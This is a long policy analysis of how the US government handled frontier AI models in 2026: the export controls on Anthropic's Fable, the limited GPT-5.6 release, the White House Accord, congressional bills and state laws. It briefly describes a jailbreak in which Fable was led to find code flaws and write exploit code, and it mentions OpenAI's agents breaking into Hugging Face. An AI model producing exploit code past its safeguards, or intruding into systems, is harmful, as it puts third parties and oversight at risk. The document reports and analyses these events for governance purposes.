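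David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's response and said its dealings with the government had created a lack of trust.

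Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. The company said it had received only verbal evidence and that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and three less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, even its small Haiku 4.5.

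Anthropic obviously wanted this result, but it named the models it had used, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. The government does not seem to have published a competing test. On the public evidence, the jailbreak was minor. Officials may still have worried that a jailbreak that had unlocked harmless work would unlock something worse within days, and they could not have ruled that out in an afternoon.

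Under the voluntary testing system, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had helped Anthropic's staff attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the release. None of them found a universal jailbreak. Those tests did not protect Anthropic when a different part of the government received an alarming report from another company.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

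The Commerce Department cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the department's use of these powers as novel in several ways.

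One difficulty was showing that the models were controlled "technology". The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and the department didn't name one. Rozenshtein thinks a model's weights fit the definition best, but Fable's weights never left Anthropic's servers. A control on weights alone would have covered Anthropic's foreign employees but not its customers, and it might have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

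The department also had to treat using a model as an export. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law counts this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Using a model would fall under this rule only if answering a prompt released the technology behind the answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points to a 2016 rule in which the bureau explained that potential access is not a release, since it doesn't reveal the technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had also told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that the law didn't already cover it.

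One possible reply is that access to a model might in effect give the technology away. Foreign laboratories can copy some of its abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers, a process called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay counters that the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner an ordinary finished program as a deemed export, even though engineers can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

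Rozenshtein raised the better reply, that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology. Working attack code sent to a foreign hacker is a plausible example. But this would justify controlling only the dangerous answers, not the whole model, unless the safeguards were too weak to separate those answers from the rest. Whether they were too weak is part of the factual dispute over Amazon's report.

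The letter was also broader than the regulation behind it. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the department applied it to every foreign person, including a Canadian using Fable for legal work.

Export law also does not stop an American from using an American model at home. Fable disappeared in the United States in June only because Anthropic couldn't separate its users by citizenship or residence in time. A company that had already verified those details could have kept its domestic service running, so the government's power over domestic releases depends partly on a practical problem that developers could solve.

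### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual law on court review of agencies, so challengers are mainly limited to claiming that officials exceeded their powers or broke the Constitution. Legion argued that no statute authorised the letter. It also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides something of vast economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had struck down Trump's emergency tariffs that February, and Rasser considers the doctrine central to that decision.

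Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. No court therefore decided whether the department had the power it used. The arguments against the department look stronger to an outsider, but a company can still fear an untested power, because winning in court a year later would not bring back the customers it had lost.

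### The terms of return

In a letter of 26 June quoted by Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". He exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

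By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI judged the old safeguards to be that strong, it would have been useful to ask for its assessment before 12 June.

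According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

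Anthropic's own list was longer. For models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, it promised to give designated officials expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, with company staff to help them test both. It would also tell the government about serious jailbreaks and set aside computing power for government testing and research.

Much of this resembles the voluntary testing agreement of 2024, but that agreement had no known penalty for a company that stopped cooperating. Now a cabinet secretary had warned Anthropic in writing that its models could lose their foreign users again. It is uncertain whether the warning would survive a court challenge, and it applied only to Anthropic.

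### The request to hold back GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed the government GPT-5.6 and its release plans before the launch. On 26 June, while Fable was still unavailable, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release the model to a small group of trusted partners. It said it had shared the partners' identities with the government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) goes further and describes them as organisations the government had vetted.

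Sam Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and wrote that the process wasn't quite what OpenAI considered optimal. OpenAI presented the delay as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later models. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad release, twelve days after the limited one.

The request had no publicly known basis in a statute or written order, and OpenAI could apparently have refused without breaking any law. But OpenAI had seen the Commerce Department remove a competitor's best models from the market two weeks earlier, so it is hard to treat the request as an ordinary one.

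### Is this a licensing system?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article for the legal publication Lawfare. He made the argument at length in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argued that no single step amounted to licensing, but that together the steps let the president set the standards for new models, choose who gets them early and decide when the public gets them. Some people on the right agreed, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made the same case on the day of OpenAI's announcement.

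Executive Order 14409, which created the voluntary review, does not contradict this. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer stops agencies from using the section as a source of licensing power, but it does not stop the Commerce Department from using export law. Commentary in Just Security adds that the order could not have created compulsory licensing anyway without a statute behind it. The disclaimer is accurate as law, but Conner's argument is about what happened in practice.

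In an ordinary licensing system, a company applies before it sells a product, officials decide by known criteria, and selling without a licence is illegal. Anthropic's case fits this poorly because it released Fable without applying to anyone, then needed a licence for 18 days, but only for foreign users. OpenAI's case is closer because it waited for approval before a full release, although no known rule required this.

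Neither company got the main benefit of a licence, which is being able to rely on it. Lutnick kept the option of restoring the controls on Anthropic's models, and the go-ahead OpenAI received gave it no publicly known legal protection. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the arrangement "the worst version" of licensing for similar reasons.

"De facto licensing" fairly describes the pressure on both companies in June 2026. It is less certain that the term describes a lasting system, because the argument rests on two cases from the same month. Evidence that later models also waited for permission would make the argument much stronger, but the government's framework for reviewing them is secret. Conner's open questions include which models the framework covers and whether developers may still share them with foreign governments.

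### The government as a customer

The administration had already used its purchasing power against Anthropic. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after Anthropic sought limits on military use of its models. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with his department.

The statute behind the supply chain risk label lets the Pentagon exclude risky suppliers from certain purchases. A federal judge found that Congress aimed it at covert sabotage, not contract disputes, according to a litigation update from Chambers. The judge also described a related presidential directive as "a permanent debarment" with no process before or after. Anthropic filed a second case in a Washington appeals court under another purchasing law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply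 Chain Risk Label*.

Purchasing rules can deprive a developer of government contracts and drive away contractors, but they cannot stop it from releasing a model to everyone else. This dispute was about how the military could use the models, not about testing them, but it still affects how people interpret the events of June. The government reportedly had no plans to apply similar export controls to other models with comparable hacking abilities, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the action against Anthropic. This does not prove retaliation, but the government could have answered that suspicion more easily if it had published a standard for all developers.

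### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISSI, did not sign. Trump also signed an order that day on the term "super intelligence". It left the legal definition of AI unchanged, as the law firm Arnold & Porter noted in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

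The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). When a reporter asked about regulation, Trump spoke of "tremendous self-regulation" and named the Justice Department and the FBI as bodies that could deal with wrongdoing (IANS, 2026, *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’*). But those agencies enforce laws, and breaking a voluntary promise is not in itself a crime.

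The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. On 3 December its chairs and the companies agreed dates for four goals of what Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls a "nonbinding accord":

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal team that monitors the safety of its models.
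- By the same date, it is to hire an outside auditor.
- By 31 January 2027, minimum standards for internal controls are due.
- Reviews by company boards also have a January date, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

The dates are an improvement on the White House commitments of July 2023, which had none. In January, an outsider will be able to ask whether Meta has hired an auditor and expect a yes or a no, though it will be much harder to learn whether the auditor is any good.

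In November the administration still had not said how it would monitor the companies, ABC News reported. The auditors are the closest thing to a check on them, but each company chooses its own. Companies also choose their financial auditors, but the law regulates who may do that work and what they must examine. No comparable federal law covers AI safety audits. The auditors are also due a month before the minimum standards, so they may begin work with no common standard to audit against.

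The accord carries no penalty for a missed deadline, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). A company that broke its promises would risk embarrassment and the president's anger. After June it might also fear an export-control letter, though nothing known about the accord links it to such letters. Anthropic's position is unusual among the six because Lutnick has separately told it what could happen if it breaks the promises it made in June.

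### Discretion or a published rule

The 2024 reporting proposal was a rule with a numerical threshold. Companies could comment on the threshold and work out in advance whether the rule applied to them. The export-control letter was discretionary, meaning that officials used their own judgement to decide a single case. The requests and pledges also depended on discretion, with even less legal basis.

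| Measure | Published criteria | Warning to companies | What a company could do | Formal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty, as proposed in 2024 | Computing threshold | Public comment first | Go to court | Fine or prison |
| Export-control letter | None | Immediate effect | Go to court on limited grounds | Fine or prison |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | None | Not known | Refuse | None known |
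| White House Accord | Dates, with standards to follow | Four to eight weeks | Refuse | None |

Officials can act faster at their own discretion than by writing a rule. The government acted within about a day of hearing from Amazon, by Rasser's account, whereas the Bureau of Industry and Security had worked on its reporting rule for months without finishing it. Discretion also lets officials act on secret evidence and on dangers that the rules' writers did not foresee.

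Published thresholds become less useful over time. A company can keep a training run just below a computing limit, more efficient methods can produce the same abilities with less computing, and further training can change what a finished model does without exceeding the limit. Tech Policy Press lists these problems and concludes that a threshold should only identify models for closer examination. That seems right for both the government's classified hacking test and the threshold of 10^26 operations.

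One argument for rules is fairness. Conner imagines a White House that gives one political party early access to a powerful model as a "trusted partner" and denies it to the other. Nobody has shown that anything like this happened, but it would be hard to detect without public criteria. Rules also help customers plan. Legion told the court that losing Fable was eroding its viability as a business, and some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch". Rasser warns that unpredictable shutdowns could push foreign customers towards Chinese models.

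Officials writing a rule also have to decide how much danger justifies withdrawing a model. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough, the same standard would halt nearly every new release in the industry. The company supports giving the government power to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power days before the letter arrived. Anthropic was therefore objecting to how the government had made the decision as well as to the decision itself.

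Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish technical criteria for models of concern, using a temporary category on the export-control list. This would make the department's existing power somewhat more like a rule, since developers would know which abilities worried the government. They would still not know whether remote use is an export.

Rasser proposes a new statutory agency built around CAISI. The agency would have 30 days to review a model before release. If a serious threat appeared later, it could complete an emergency review within 72 hours and issue a temporary order, followed by written findings within 30 days. Orders would lapse if officials missed their deadlines, and companies could go to court. Remedies would range from a patch for a narrow jailbreak to a temporary restriction for an urgent threat.

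Three days is very little time to examine a frontier model, but Rasser argues that the agency would already know the model from its earlier review and would only need to check one specific claim. Under this process, CAISI could have received Amazon's report on Friday in June and given an opinion by Monday. CAISI would need far more than its roughly 30 staff to do this reliably.

The argument for discretion is strongest in a real emergency, and Rasser's proposal keeps an emergency power. But it would require the government to give reasons and set an end date when it acts. It is hard to see how omitting either made anyone safer in June. The government could have kept the details of the jailbreak secret and still told Anthropic in writing what it had to fix.

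## What has Congress proposed, and what do state laws already require?

Only Congress could create an agency like the one Rasser proposed, and by early December 2026 it had not done so. Members of both parties had been writing bills on the testing office since 2024, and after the shutdowns and accidents of summer 2026 they wrote more bills on the models themselves. None of these bills had become law. The Axios column *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2 December 2026) reported "no new laws, no real enforcement" in the eleven weeks since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown. A California law on frontier models was already in force, and laws in New York and Illinois were due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

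### What a statute could add

A statute could give the testing office five things it lacks:

- A permanent mandate. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could rewrite the office's tasks in a press statement because no law had set them.
- More money, over several years.
- A duty on developers to submit their models. Without one, Meta could still be "in talks" two years after OpenAI signed.
- Protection from political direction, such as a fixed term for the director or a duty to publish results.
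- Power to act on what the tests find, held by the office itself or by someone it reports to.

Congress could grant any of these without the others. For example, it could make the office permanent but leave it as weak as before, which is roughly what the earliest bills would have done.

### Bills to make the office permanent

In July 2024 a Senate committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have written the US AI Safety Institute into law. A House committee approved a similar bill that September. Neither reached a final vote, and both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

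Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell reintroduced the Senate bill in February 2026, with CAISI in place of the old institute, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). It would still rely on voluntary standards and testing. The bill would also extend until 2035 NIST's authority to hire critical technical experts, according to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). This provision is useful because CAISI recruits from the same small pool as the AI companies.

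Representative Ted Lieu's American Leadership in AI Act, from April 2026, would have the office write standards on reliability, robustness, security and safety, according to BillTrack50's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026). Lutnick had removed "safety" from the office's mission ten months earlier.

The AI Security and Innovation Act got further. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 18 June 2026, and the House science committee approved it a week later (AIP, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026*, 2026). The vote was unanimous, according to Roll Call (2026). The bill would rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, less than the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, wanted.

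The sponsor, Obernolte, apparently did too. He had said that the office probably needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. A broader draft that he wrote with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would authorise $100 million a year for three years, FedScoop reported. That would exceed the British institute's budget, while $20 million would be about a quarter of it. But an authorisation only permits spending. Congress has to provide the money in a separate law, and it can provide less.

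These bills would do little to limit political direction of the office. Under the Obernolte–Trahan draft, the Commerce Secretary would appoint its director, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Making the office permanent would not by itself make its director harder to remove, and such a law would probably not have saved Collin Burns's job in April 2026. Requiring the office to publish test results by a fixed date might protect it better, because officials could not then have stopped its reports on American models with an instruction, as they did in June 2026.

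### Bills to displace state laws

Many Republicans, and much of the AI industry, wanted Congress to override state AI laws, a step lawyers call preemption. The most direct attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, and Republican lawmakers then worked with the administration on a legislative framework, according to MeriTalk. They needed Congress because an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

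The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws for three years. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish frameworks and reports on their models' risks and hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to audit whether they complied. CAISI would certify the auditors, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

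This would have given CAISI a substantial job suited to a standards laboratory. But the auditors would mainly have checked compliance with transparency rules, and CAISI's guidance would have stayed voluntary. One safety group said the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The objection has some force, because California already required large developers to publish frameworks, and the new element in the federal plan was the audit.

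In July Obernolte and Trahan turned the part on frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with duties that vary by the developer's size. The bill also covered incident reports, and its sponsors wanted uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add language on containing models and to hold a committee vote in September, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

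According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators went further that month with a draft that would override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models. By then, supporters of preemption had to offer much more in exchange for it than they had a year earlier.

### Bills to require testing

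Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing in September 2025. Their bill would bar developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part in an evaluation programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, would run the programme rather than CAISI.

A July 2026 House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The bill covers only the last step, acting on a danger. That power is of limited use without testing, because officials would have to learn of the danger from an accident or from another company.

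Three later proposals combine testing with a power to block. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them for Transformer on 4 December. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and leave stronger state laws in force.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release and before the companies' own staff used them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI could also require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain human oversight. Hashim and his co-authors conclude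 that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, as in ordinary licensing. Hashim and colleagues describe it as formalising what the Trump administration already does. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would not include binding federal safety standards. Under both bills, independent organisations would test the models, so developers would not have to give them to government testers.

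The SAFE AI Act is therefore closest to a compulsory version of the 2024 agreements, and it would require far more staff. If CAISI split its roughly 30 staff equally among the six companies that signed the White House Accord, each company would get five evaluators and nobody would be left to write standards or test Chinese models. Another weakness is that most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If Trump signed the bill in June 2027, the delayed measures would begin in December 2028.

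| Bill | Main proposal | Furthest known stage by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Permanent office, voluntary standards | Introduced in the Senate |
| American Leadership in AI Act | Permanent office, standards that include safety | In House committee |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Permanent office, $20 million a year | Approved by House committee |
| Great American AI Act | Permanent office, audits, override of state laws | Discussion draft |
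| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Compulsory evaluation run by the Energy Department | Introduced in the Senate |
| House "kill switch" bill | Power to shut down or restrict models | Announced in July |
| FRONTIER Act | Audits and incident reports; later version adds power to block | Revised without Obernolte's formal support |
| MONITOR Act | Approval needed before release | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Government testing, safety standards, power to block | Discussion draft |

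Any of these that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

### Amodei's proposal

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published an outline for a law that would reach further into the companies than any voluntary agreement has. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt to AI development as neither feasible nor desirable, but argues that the industry must slow down enough to build AI safely. His outline has five parts:

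- Companies would assess the risks of every frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models for dangers in biology, hacking, loss of control and other areas of national security.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
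- A much more capable model would have to wait before it could help to build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
- A qualified agency would control how fast abilities advance across the industry, by holding back models that reach a set level of ability without safeguards to match.

Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the testing part would let the government block a release, internal use or a training run that posed an "unacceptable risk to the public". The power over training matters because CAISI's agreements cover access to major new models around their release, and a model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it. In *AI*, a commentary on the essay, Parekh (2026) described the combined proposals as "something close to a license to train".

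Amodei also asked for a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" like the one Anthropic had faced in June.

Anthropic already waits before using its models for research on their successors, but only for 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants the law to require. A company acting alone loses ground to competitors every day it waits, so it will probably choose a short wait even if it thinks a longer one would be safer. This is the best argument for a common rule, and it applies equally to the time companies allow for outside tests.

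OpenAI's leaders published their own essay on the same day, calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes. According to Parekh, the essay does not specify a government role or a means of enforcement.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leading companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that testing and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while businesses that make many small custom models could not afford them.

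Sacks is right about fixed costs, since a month of outside testing takes a much larger share of a startup's income than of Anthropic's. But his objection depends on which companies have to be tested. Amodei's outline concerns frontier models, and the Great American AI Act would have applied its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which would exempt nearly every startup. However, a revenue threshold could also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially those that anyone can download and alter. A threshold based on a model's capabilities would cover these, but it would also bring back some of the costs that Sacks complains about.

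A draft bill that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers before the essay is better evidence of self-interest. Politico obtained the draft in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the story. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, and the bill would override some state rules.

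It is hard to show that an unreleased model poses an "imminent" risk. If evaluators found that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the company could argue that the risk was serious but not imminent, because nobody had yet tried it. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was.

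If this was capture, it differed from the kind Sacks described, since it would have protected a large company from the government more than from startups. Amodei's November outline would constrain Anthropic more than the draft would have, with a looser standard for blocking a model and more room for state laws, although an outline commits the company to less than the text of a bill.

Sacks's opinion also matters because Trump can veto a bill. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections and will take control in January 2027, but overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said that AI would be a top priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek that the administration would veto anything Congress passed, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans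 might now cooperate on safety. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to favour a light-touch law. If so, a bill that only made the office permanent would be more likely to become law than the SAFE AI Act.

### What the states already require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. Most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and use those assessments in release decisions. For each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators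 were involved.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

The duty to follow a published framework goes beyond the White House commitments of 2023, which left open how test results would affect a release. California can now sue a large developer for not following its own framework. But the developer writes the framework, so it can avoid a lawsuit by promising little. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), argues that California's choices in carrying out the law will have effects across the United States and abroad.

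New York's RAISE Act is similar but requires faster reporting. From 1 January 2027, developers above the same revenue threshold must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The White House Accord's deadline for hiring auditors comes a year or more earlier, but missing it carries no fine.

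A $1 million fine is a weak deterrent because it is only 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that just meets the threshold, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Google. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed federal penalties tied to a company's global revenue and rising with repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026). The state laws probably influence companies more through publicity and the risk of a court case than through fines.

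None of the three laws requires a developer to submit a model to government testers before release. A company could comply with SB 53 by truthfully reporting that no outsider had tested its model.

SB 53 leaves room for federal standards. A large developer must describe how its framework incorporates national and international standards. CAISI's guidance could serve as one of these, but the law doesn't require developers to use it. California may also let companies satisfy its incident rule by following an equivalent federal rule, though Congress has not yet passed one. Illinois's auditors will also need agreed methods, which CAISI is well placed to supply.

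### Washington or the states?

The case for leaving frontier models to the federal government begins with its expertise, which is a reason for it to run the tests but not to forbid state laws. The record of voluntary testing supports the point about expertise, since no state could easily assemble teams like those that tested o1 and ChatGPT Agent. California could still require outside testing before release and accept a test by CAISI as proof. Good testers evidently don't need to work for the government that writes the rules, because Britain's institute, which has no authority over American companies, found many of the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic repaired.

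Access to classified information is a stronger argument for federal rather than state oversight. State officials generally cannot see the intelligence behind a classified test, and they could not judge a model against the NSA's secret threshold. But federal secrecy has also left the public with less information, while SB 53 requires developers to publish something about every new frontier model. A federal law could partly address this by requiring unclassified summaries.

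Companies also want one rule for the whole country. The present differences between state laws are manageable, because a developer that reports every incident within 24 hours will meet both California's deadline and New York's, but dozens of conflicting laws would be much worse. Voluntary federal testing has not provided one rule either, since the government treated Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta differently in June 2026. If Congress had overridden the state laws then without adding duties of its own, large developers would have had no general safety rule to follow.

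The states acted mainly because no federal law requires developers to address these risks. Supporters of the voluntary system can fairly reply that OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models for two years without such a law and fixed flaws that the testers found. But such cooperation is weakest when it conflicts with a developer's other interests. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.5 without waiting for UK AISI's final check of its safeguards.

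The state laws would not have required a delay either, unless OpenAI had promised one in its own framework. So far the states have made companies disclose more but have not made testing compulsory. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a floor, so that the federal government could run the tests and states could still demand more. The three leading bills of December 2026 take the same approach. Companies would lose some uniformity in the rules, but a weak federal law would do less damage because it could not override a stronger one in California.
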